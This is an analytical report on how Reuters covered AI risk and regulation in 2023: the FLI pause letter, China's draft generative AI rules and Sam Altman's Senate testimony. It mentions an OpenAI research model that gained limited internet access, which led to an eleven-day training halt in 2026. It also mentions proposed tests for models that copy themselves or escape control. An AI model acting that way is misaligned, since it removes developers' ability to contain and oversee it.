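# Reuters reporting on AI risk and regulation, March to June 2023

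## Reuters and the open letter calling for a pause, March 2023

Reuters is an international news agency that sells its reports to other outlets, which print them in full or edit them. In the spring of 2023 it covered four events that brought the risks and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) to a wide public. These were an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, China's draft rules for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content on request), testimony by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a US Senate subcommittee, and Altman's remark that OpenAI might leave the European Union.

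Some clients publish agency stories unedited. ThePrint, an Indian news site, ran *Elon Musk & experts urge pause on training AI systems more powerful* with a note at the foot saying that the text is "auto generated from the Reuters news service". Reuters also rewrites its stories during the day, and a client that took an early version may leave it online for years, so two people who have read "the Reuters story" may have read different texts.

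All four events followed two releases by OpenAI. The company opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. By January 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, according to Shani Murray of the University of California, Irvine. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023.

Press coverage of AI increased over the same months and more often presented AI as a danger. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. From each six-month period they drew 200 sentences in which software had found language of danger or risk, and two people coded them. The two coders judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the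 sentences from before the release, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it. These percentages apply only to sentences with such language, and the share of articles containing any of it rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Reuters was not among the 18 sites, so the study does not measure its coverage.

### The letter and the story of 29 March

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has warned about risks from AI since 2014, issued the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. FLI called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside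 experts would audit. FLI said it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general. It also listed seven measures for governments and developers to work on, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm.

The letter reached the press on 29 March. TIME published *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) at 04:01 GMT. Inquirer Business (2023) in Manila carried an early version of the Reuters story, *Musk, experts urge pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4*, at 2:45 p.m. local time (06:45 GMT). ThePrint credits that version to Jyoti Narayan in Bengaluru and Krystal Hu in New York. They reported more than 1,000 signatories, including Elon Musk, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind, and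 the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Altman had not signed. The only person they quoted on the letter's merits was Gary Marcus, a signatory and emeritus professor at New York University, who said it "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right".

A critic arrived some hours later. For Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), which the metals-trading site Kitco printed, two more reporters had joined, in London and Stockholm. They quoted Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who said that such statements "are meant to raise hype" and saw no need "to pull the handbrake". Björklund wanted stricter transparency requirements for researchers in place of a pause. (She is also a co-author of the press study, which is worth remembering when she and her colleagues describe the coverage after ChatGPT as "much more alarmist".)

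By 13:52, when Investing.com's British site carried the story under the same headline, Narayan, Hu and colleagues (2023) had replaced Björklund with James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor and former White House official. Grimmelmann called Musk's signature "deeply hypocritical", given how Tesla had resisted accountability for its self-driving software. He thought a pause was a good idea but found the letter too vague. Venkatasubramanian said few companies have the resources to build such models. The later version is better reported and more critical of Musk, but it includes nobody who opposes a pause.

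The same rewrite also narrowed the description of the danger. FLI had written of "profound risks to society and humanity", and Reuters kept both nouns in its opening sentence through the morning. The version on Investing.com refers to risks to "society" only, which matches the headline. Reuters may have cut "humanity" for length. The word pointed to the largest of FLI's fears, but the story still conveyed that fear because it now included, for the first time, FLI's question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

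Reuters also departed from the letter in two more important ways. In the Manila copy, it wrote that the signatories wanted a pause in "training" systems more powerful than GPT-4, as FLI had asked. From the next version on, it wrote "developing", which is a wider activity, and two days later it wrote of "an urgent pause in research". Björklund was answering that wider demand when she argued against pausing research. The second departure was a large omission for a story about regulation. Reuters mentioned that FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers, but it did not report in any of that day's copies that FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop the training runs.

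### The funding claim

The Manila copy contains nothing about FLI's funding. Arise TV's *Musk, Experts Urge Pause on AI Systems, Citing ‘Risks to Society’*, a slightly later version on a Nigerian channel's site, says FLI "is primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", along with two other donors, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Reuters cited the EU transparency register, a public list in which organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their finances. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk and Tech Experts Call for a Pause on ‘Dangerous’ AI* (2023) repeated the claim the same day, citing Reuters, as did other outlets. The claim suggested a motive, because Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later left it. If the money behind the letter was mostly his, the call for a pause looked like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

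Reuters repeated the claim on 31 March in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Jamaican site Our Today printed the Reuters text that day with the words "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation". Reuters later added a notice at the top of its own page saying that the Musk Foundation is "a major, not the primary donor to FLI". The copy of the article on the finance site FX Empire (Coulter, 2023) dates the change to 5 April, 12:30 GMT.

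Reuters also changed the 29 March story, apparently within minutes. The Indonesian outlet Kontan published Reuters' *Elon Musk and Others Urge AI Pause, Citing Risks to Society* (2023) on 5 April at 7:34 pm (12:34 GMT if the stamp is in Jakarta time). Kontan's copy describes the Musk Foundation as "a major donor", while older copies, such as those on Kitco and the Utah site KSL, kept "primarily funded". The new sentence is clumsy enough to suggest that the Musk Foundation gives money to Founders Pledge. Kontan's copy has no correction notice, so its readers could not tell that the story had changed.

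| Copy | Time stamp | Risks to | Musk Foundation | People quoted on the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquirer Business | 29 March, 14:45 | society and humanity | no mention | Marcus |
| Arise TV | none | society and humanity | primary funder | Marcus |
| Reuters, on Kitco | 29 March | society and humanity | primary funder | Marcus, Björklund |
| Narayan and colleagues, on Investing.com | 29 March, 13:52 | society | primary funder | Marcus, Grimmelmann, Venkatasubramanian |
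| Reuters, on Kontan | 5 April, 19:34 | society | major donor | Marcus, Grimmelmann, Venkatasubramanian |

FLI describes Musk's role as smaller still. According to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Musk provided seed funding for a programme of academic grants in AI safety shortly after 2014, but "our largest donor by far" is Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a site that tracks the funding of non-profits, puts that gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. FLI and Reuters may differ partly because the EU register covers a single financial year, while FLI describes its whole history. Even so, readers who learned of the Musk Foundation but not of Buterin had a misleading picture of the institute, and Reuters did not add Buterin's name in its correction.

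The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), published on 31 March, names FLI's staff as the writers, in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations. The remaining signatories saw the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI also admitted in the FAQs that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked before its embargo ended.

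### The researchers whom FLI had cited

The 31 March story was mainly about objections from four researchers whose work the letter cited. FLI had cited twelve works to support the letter's opening claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of ethical AI research at Google who was by then at the AI company Hugging Face, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also accused FLI of "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and so setting priorities that suited its supporters, and called it "a privilege" to be able to ignore the harm that AI was already doing. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who also co-wrote the paper, had attacked the letter on Twitter.

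Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected for a different reason. A paper she co-wrote, which FLI cited, had argued that present-day AI could already worsen existential threats, for example by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought the company.

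Tegmark answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserve attention, and that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and another of the cited researchers, stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to consider "black swan" events, which look unlikely but would be devastating.

The letter bears out Mitchell's complaint about the threshold. FLI did not define "powerful". In its answers of 31 March, it proposed the total computation in a training run as a good proxy and said that a pause could apply above "some threshold", but gave no number. OpenAI had not published how much computation it used for GPT-4, so an outsider could not have worked out the number with any confidence.

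The letter only partly supports Mitchell on present harms. FLI wrote about propaganda, automated jobs and liability for damage, but did not use the words "bias" or "discrimination", the harms that critics most often accused it of neglecting. Two days after the letter reached the press, FLI put discrimination and bias first in its list of current harms.

Mitchell's charge about questionable ideas also has some support. FLI supported its statement that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" by citing two works, one by OpenAI and the other by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. FLI conceded in its answers that it was assuming that AI as capable as people at almost any task is possible and may come sooner than many expected. It added a caveat that the letter does not include: "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

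Dori-Hacohen's case is the hardest to settle, and it depends on Tegmark's own test. The sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and her paper is about systems without it, so by that test FLI cited her for a claim she had not made. FLI could reply that it regarded the systems of 2023 as nearly human-competitive already, which would make a paper on current AI relevant evidence. But that reply assumes the point the two sides disputed. Her objection shows that one can fear grave harm from AI without accepting FLI's reason for the fear, and hence without accepting a limit set just above GPT-4, though it does not show that the sentence is false.

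### Geoffrey Hinton and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who had just left Google, told Reuters that AI was an existential risk, and close enough that people needed to work hard on it right away (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than climate change*, 5 May 2023). He had not signed the pause letter, and he called a halt to research "utterly unrealistic".

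On 30 May Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which Hinton did sign. Its signatories call reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Reuters reported the same day, in *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI*, that Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic, a rival AI company, were among more than 350 signatories. Unlike the pause letter, the statement contains no demand that any of them stop doing anything, which helps explain how they could sign it.

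### What became of the call

No leading laboratory paused in 2023. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's own plans, not an agreement with anyone. Musk said in June that he had never expected the companies to agree to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause he*, Fortune). Tegmark had not expected it either. In September, when the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, he told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were caught in a "race to the bottom".

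FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from autumn 2025, went further than the pause letter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no six-month limit, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". FLI counts 134,015 signatures on it, against 31,810 on the pause letter. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) led with the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and named Hinton and Bengio after them. It said that FLI "was supported early on" by Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn. This is much closer to FLI's own account of its funding than either of Reuters' 2023 descriptions, though it still omits Buterin.

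OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some work in 2026, acting separately and for their own reasons. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller research continued. FLI had asked all laboratories to pause at the same time for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify.

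## China's draft rules for generative AI, April 2023

On 11 April 2023, thirteen days after the pause letter reached the press, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI and asked for comments. Reuters covered the draft the same day in nine short paragraphs. *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* (Ye, 2023) summarised what the CAC wanted from companies and quoted no company, lawyer or critic. The choice of copy matters less here than it did with the pause letter, because the text in the Lincoln Daily News of Illinois matches that in Pakistan's Aaj English TV, *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, apart from some stock-exchange codes.

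### The story and the draft

Ye led with the security assessment. Article 6 of the draft requires providers to submit one to the CAC before offering a generative AI service to the public, according to *Translation*, the English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) for Stanford University's DigiChina project. Ye got this right but left out the rest of Article 6, which also requires providers to file details of their algorithms.

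The line about "core socialist values" comes from Article 4, where the CAC also listed forbidden content, including subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, false information and anything that may upset the economic or social order. The same article sets out the duty to prevent discrimination. Ye mentioned algorithm design and the choice of training data, but the duty also covers later stages, up to the running of the service.

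Ye wrote that providers would be responsible for the "legitimacy" of training data. Article 7 makes them responsible for the legality of their sources, but it also sets conditions on the data itself. The data must not infringe intellectual property, personal information in it needs consent or another legal basis, and the provider must be able to ensure that the data is true, accurate, objective and diverse. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, one of the translators and a member of OpenAI's board at the time, discussed these conditions in DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* She expected Chinese developers to struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign rivals. Ye's summary omitted these conditions, which may have been the most burdensome part of the draft.

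Article 9 requires the collection of users' real identities, much as Ye described. The 10 May deadline is also correct. Ye's statement that the rules should take effect "sometime this year" is based on Article 21, where the CAC gave the year 2023 and left the day and month blank.

The story is least accurate on penalties. Ye wrote that providers "will be fined, have their services suspended, or even face criminal investigations". Under Article 20, the authorities would first apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws set no penalty, they would warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They would suspend the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if the provider refused or the case was serious. The maximum fine was about $14,200, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown,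 *Gen AI* (2023). Suspension was a greater threat than the fine to a company the size of Baidu, which runs China's main search engine.

When a model gave a bad answer, Articles 13 and 15 required the company to stop generating such content, filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it would not produce the content again. Ye's sentence on the three-month limit could also mislead, because it sounds as if the company had three months to deal with the answer.

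Ye's largest omission was the duty of accuracy. Under Article 4, generated content "shall be true and accurate". No developer could promise this, because language models learn patterns in text and often produce fluent statements that are false. In *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, Huang and Curl described the requirement as a step beyond the CAC's earlier rules, which had concentrated on outputs that threatened national security. Few readers would have guessed from Ye's phrase "inappropriate content" that the three-month limit applied to any content that broke the rules, so that a wrong date in a history answer would have triggered the same duty to retrain as a call for separatism.

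The draft's scope is less clear, and Ye said only that it concerned offerings "to the public". Under Article 5, a company that lets others build on its model through a programming interface is responsible for everything they generate with it. Article 2, in the DigiChina translation, covers "research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as public services. Toner found this puzzling because the other articles are about providers. The Chinese sentence can also mean that the rules apply to those who develop or use such products to serve the public in mainland China. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, gives roughly this reading. If it is right, Ye's phrase was adequate, though it left out the companies that provide programming interfaces.

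### Launching a chatbot under the draft

A company that wants to open its chatbot to the public in China would first complete a security assessment under 2018 provisions on public forums, live streaming and similar services. It could assess itself or hire an outside agency, according to Inside Privacy. The assessment covers matters such as how the company verifies users' identities, protects personal information and reviews content. The company would also file its algorithm, giving its own name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report.

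Next the company checks its data, both the huge body of text used to train the model initially and the smaller sets used to refine it. It removes material that infringes copyright, finds a legal basis for using any personal information and checks that the rest is accurate. If people label data for the model, the company writes rules for them, trains them and spot-checks their work. It also needs records of all this, because the CAC may ask where the data came from and how good it is. Mayer Brown warned that developers use most of their training data without permission from its creators, and that a model cannot identify which material infringes the creators' rights.

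Under the draft rules, a company would have to ask each user for real identity information when its chatbot opens. It would also have to state who the service is for and take steps to prevent addiction and excessive reliance. It could not build profiles of users from what they type, or share their inputs with others unless another law allowed it.

Under the draft rules, if one user got a chatbot to argue for Taiwan's independence and another reported the answer to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the company would have to stop such answers, add a filter and retrain the model within three months. If the first user was breaking the law, the company would also have to suspend or end that user's access. If the company did nothing, the authorities could suspend the chatbot. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writing in the DigiChina collection, thought that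 China's keyword-based censorship would not work on generative models. He expected companies to rely partly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer.

### Which dangers

Reuters placed the draft among governments' efforts to "mitigate the dangers of the emerging technology" without naming the dangers, so readers who had read about the pause letter two weeks earlier could have mistaken the draft for China's response to it. The CAC's draft addressed forbidden or false content, unlawful data, discrimination, privacy and users' dependence on the service. It did not mention systems that escape human control, and it set no limit on how capable a model could be.

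The pause letter also applies to the training of a model, whereas the draft applies to the opening of a service to the public. Under the draft, a laboratory could have trained a model far more powerful than GPT-4 for its own use without submitting a security assessment, while a modest chatbot on a public website would have needed one. The assessment's criteria came from rules for online forums, so it did not test for dangerous abilities, although Ye's opening sentence might suggest to an English reader that it did.

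Specialists disagreed about the CAC's main aim. Triolo thought it wanted to push companies towards "political alignment" in their models. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, another of the translators, found the draft unsurprising because its lists of prohibited content and its placing of liability on service providers resembled the CAC's earlier rules for online media. Caroline Meinhardt, a former student editor at DigiChina, took the draft as a sign that China would crack down on the mass collection of data behind generative AI. The origin of the security assessment supports Triolo and Creemers. But Meinhardt's reading explains the ban on profiling and the right to have personal information deleted, which censorship does not.

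Reuters' framing is defensible if "dangers" has a wide meaning. Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* likewise describes the final rules as an attempt to mitigate risks. Ye mentioned ChatGPT and the new models from Baidu, SenseTime and Alibaba, but left out the rules that China already had. The Diplomat's *China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI* (2023) described the rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media) that China had begun to enforce in January. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that those rules covered almost the same applications as the April draft. He thought the CAC had written them with deepfakes in mind, then rushed out the April draft when chatbots made text the more urgent problem.

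### From the draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC and six other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures, on 10 July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. The table compares the duties Ye reported with the text of *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

| Duty in the Reuters story | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
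|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | All services for the public (Art. 6) | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Core socialist values | Content must reflect them (Art. 4) | Providers and users must uphold them (Art. 4) |
| Lawful training data | Lawful sources, and data of ensured accuracy (Art. 7) | Lawful sources, and "effective measures" to improve accuracy (Art. 7) |
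| Preventing discrimination | Arts. 4 and 12 | Art. 4, which adds health to the list of grounds |
| Users' real identities | Art. 9 | No article |
| Preventing a repeat | Retraining within three months (Art. 15) | Correction, with no fixed deadline, and a report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Penalties | Suspension, a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, prosecution (Art. 20) | Suspension and prosecution, with no fine of its own (Art. 21) |

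The final rules kept the duties on values, lawful data and discrimination with modest changes. They dropped Article 9 of the draft, on real identities, but this did little to free companies from the obligation. Article 9 had only invoked the Cybersecurity Law, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the deep synthesis rules require real-name verification. Fines also remain possible under other laws.

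In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng count the end of the three-month rule as a relaxation. This is true of the deadline for retraining, but a provider must now act "promptly" when it finds illegal content and report it to the authorities, which the draft did not require.

The duty Ye left out, that content be true and accurate, changed more than most of the duties in the story. Providers must now take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable, so compliance depends on their efforts rather than on the accuracy of each answer. Article 2 settles Toner's question by exempting organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The CAC and its partners also dropped the ban on profiling, limited the duty to prevent over-reliance so that it covers only minors, and added a power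 to block foreign services that break the rules.

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from government-linked research institutes. They also point out that the CAC now shared responsibility with ministries charged with promoting the industry. It is less clear how much the narrower security assessment helped companies. Eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval by 4 September 2023, but Sun and Zeng could not tell whether the law had required all of them to file.

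### The rules in force in 2026

The Interim Measures still apply. Providers had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. Companies that build on a model already on file can register their applications with a local office instead, and they had registered 955. Each application must show users which model it runs on and the filing or registration number.

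The company in Shanghai would now file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. China also has a national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025. The "GB/T" prefix marks it as recommended, and Legal 500 explains that such standards are not legally enforceable, though regulators often refer to them when judging compliance. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, nevertheless presents the standard as compulsory.

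China has since added rules for particular uses and risks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that since 1 September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Rules for AI companions, which simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact, took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they must submit a security assessment once they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Zhang and Cai (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*. In April 2026 the CAC also began a national campaign against services that had not filed or did not label their output.

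China has come a little closer to addressing the concerns of the pause letter. Under ethics rules in force since March 2026, highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings may need a review by outside experts. Legal 500 lists loss of human control among the reasons for the rules. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, directs the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no detailed duties for companies. The national legislature has included a general law on AI in its 2026 work plan but has not published a draft.

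## Sam Altman before the US Senate, 16 May 2023

Sam Altman testified before Congress for the first time on 16 May 2023, five weeks after China's internet regulator published its draft rules. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. Blumenthal began by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written, according to the official record (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024).

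### From licences to elections

Reuters reported Altman's main proposal before he spoke. Bartz and Dastin's *OpenAI chief goes before US Congress to propose licenses for building AI* opened with his plan, taken from his written testimony, to ask the US to consider licences for companies that develop powerful AI. China Daily's Hong Kong site published the same Reuters story as *OpenAI chief wants US Congress to propose licenses for AI* (2023) at 12:04 p.m. Hong Kong time, just after midnight in Washington. Bartz and Dastin also reported an objection from unnamed "technology experts" that licences could crowd out smaller companies or become irrelevant if AI changed too fast.

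Reuters changed the lead during the hearing. *OpenAI chief concerned about AI being used to compromise elections* (Bartz, Siddiqui and Dastin, 2023) began with Altman's view that the use of AI to interfere with elections was a "significant area of concern", and then quoted him saying "I am nervous about it." Licensing is in the third paragraph of an early version, published by Global News as *AI and election interference?*, with an explanation from the written testimony. In the later version on Investing.com, it is in the seventh paragraph without the explanation, and neither version includes the experts' objection.

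Reuters' clients already had news of the licensing proposal, so the agency had reason to look for something new. But readers who saw only the later version got two short paragraphs on the proposal and no argument against it.

Altman made the remark about elections in reply to Hawley, according to *Transcript*, a rush text on Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2023). Hawley had asked about research suggesting that language models can predict public opinion, which might help campaigns steer voters. Altman answered that he worried more broadly about models that persuade people one at a time. He wanted companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI, and he mentioned disclosure rules and public education.

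When Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii pointed out that labelling fake images did not require a licensing scheme, Altman replied that he wanted licences for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do in 2023. Bartz and colleagues reported the start of that exchange, about a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest, but not Altman's reply. In their story the licensing proposal comes directly after the fake picture, so a reader could easily conclude that Altman wanted licences to protect the 2024 election.

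Other outlets mostly led with regulation. CNN began with Altman urging lawmakers to regulate AI and calling its boom a potential "printing press moment". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023) opened with both companies asking for heavier regulation, which obscured their disagreement over how to do it. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman ‘nervous’ about AI election manipulation* led with his concern about elections, as Reuters had. When OpenAI published a blog post about elections in January 2024, Reuters again mentioned that Altman had told Congress he was "nervous".

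### Altman's proposal

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration is much weaker than licensing because it requires a company to inform the government but not to get its permission. Altman did not ask for a new agency in his written testimony. Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina raised that idea at the hearing, comparing AI models with nuclear power plants, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about it. Altman described his proposal most fully when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for specific reforms.

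Under this scheme, a company would first check whether its model was above the threshold. If the model was below it, the company would need no licence, though some rules might still apply. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest measure was the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a limit the government could raise or lower as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought harder to write but more accurate.

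Altman proposed that companies above a set threshold apply to a new agency for a licence. Before release, a company's model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and escaping the company's control, and independent experts would audit the results. The agency could revoke the licence if the company failed to comply with the safety standards. For international regulation, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and suggested that US power over the supply of AI chips could help establish common standards.

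The proposal is unclear about timing. Altman wanted licences for development as well as release, but a company cannot be certain what a model can do before training it. The capability test he preferred would therefore often apply only after training, although a limit on computation could apply beforehand.

Cullen O'Keefe, a research scientist at OpenAI, had made a more definite proposal in an April talk at Stanford University. According to Reuters' *AI in Washington's crosshairs but consensus far from certain* (2023), published the day before the hearing, he called for an agency that would require companies to get a licence before training a powerful model or operating the data centres for it. He suggested calling it the Office for AI Safety and Infrastructure Security, or OASIS. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that a trustworthy body could hold developers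 to safety standards, but that it mattered more to agree on the standards and the risks. Bartz and colleagues gave OASIS one sentence in the hearing story and left out the data centres, the part of the plan that went furthest beyond Altman's.

### Errors in the Reuters story

Bartz and colleagues reported that Altman gave a model able to persuade or manipulate people's beliefs as an example of a "great threshold" for licensing. In Hendrix's transcript, he calls this a "good threshold" and uses "great threshold" for a model that could help to create new biological agents. Reuters left out the biological example. These changes suit a story about elections, but they keep readers from learning that Altman ranked the biological danger higher.

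Reuters's paragraph on data is also wrong. Reuters wrote that Altman thought companies should have the right to keep their data out of AI training, but he had said that users should be able to opt out of having companies train on their data. Reuters added that he considered material on the public web "fair game". Altman did say his opt-out covered what people type into a system, not what is already on the web. But he then spoke of models searching the web and linking to pages, and did not claim a right to train on everything there. He also thought people should have more ways to get their data taken down.

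Reuters also wrote that Altman suggested licences "in general" for the development of AI models. He had suggested them only for models above a threshold, and his answer to the main criticism of licensing depended on that limit.

### Montgomery and Marcus

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She called this "precision regulation" and described four parts: stricter rules for riskier uses, a clear definition of high-risk uses, disclosure when people are dealing with AI, and impact assessments in which companies test high-risk systems for bias and other harms. Under this approach, a bank that used AI to decide on loans would face strict rules no matter who had built the model.

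She told Graham that she did not think the US needed an agency for AI, and that licences could "potentially" suit some systems. When Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey questioned her, she softened this and agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised body. Axios listed licensing as an area where the differences between IBM and OpenAI were "crystal clear". Reuters reduced her evidence to one sentence about focusing on the greatest societal harms and did not mention the disagreement.

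Hirono found a weakness in Montgomery's approach of regulating AI by its use. The same chatbot can write a joke or a fraudulent election message, so its developer cannot know in advance which rules will apply. The approach works better for a loan-scoring system, which has one purpose.

Reuters left Marcus out of its coverage of the hearing, although it had quoted him on the pause letter. He proposed a safety review, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of medicines, before any company released a system to something like 100 million people. The developer would have to show outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release, and public money for research into trustworthy AI. Because his threshold was the number of users, it could have covered a popular chatbot with limited abilities that Altman's threshold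 would have missed, but not a very capable model that a company kept to itself.

Hawley doubted that an agency would work and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies for harm. His office's press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), covers both this proposal and his questions on elections. Reuters reported only Altman's answer about elections.

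### Would licences protect large companies?

Marcus warned the senators of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He feared rules that did little except "keep out the little players", because only large companies could bear the burden. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the businesses they are supposed to watch. The Conversation's *How can Congress regulate AI?* made a similar criticism and suggested that the government license auditors instead of AI companies.

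Altman answered that regulatory pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. He did not want to slow down small start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects.

A threshold protects a start-up that stays below it. It does less for one that wants to compete with OpenAI, because that company would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. A threshold also does not stop the leading companies from influencing the standards. Altman saw some advantage in having few companies at the frontier, since the government would have fewer to watch. Blumenthal told the witnesses that unless a new agency had enough money and expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

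### The Reuters/Ipsos poll

The next day Reuters published an online poll of 4,415 US adults, which the research company Ipsos had conducted from 9 to 15 May. *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* reported that 61% saw a risk to humanity from AI, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Among 2020 Trump voters, 70% saw a risk, compared with 60% of Biden voters. The poll ended before Altman testified, so the hearing cannot have affected the answers.

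Reuters did not print the question Ipsos asked. It described the result in several ways, writing that AI "could threaten civilisation", that it "poses risks to humanity" and that it could put humanity's future at risk. These descriptions are not equivalent, since someone worried about unemployment or fake news might accept that AI "poses risks to humanity" without expecting it to end civilisation. Reuters also reported how many people "strongly agree", which suggests that Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements put to them.

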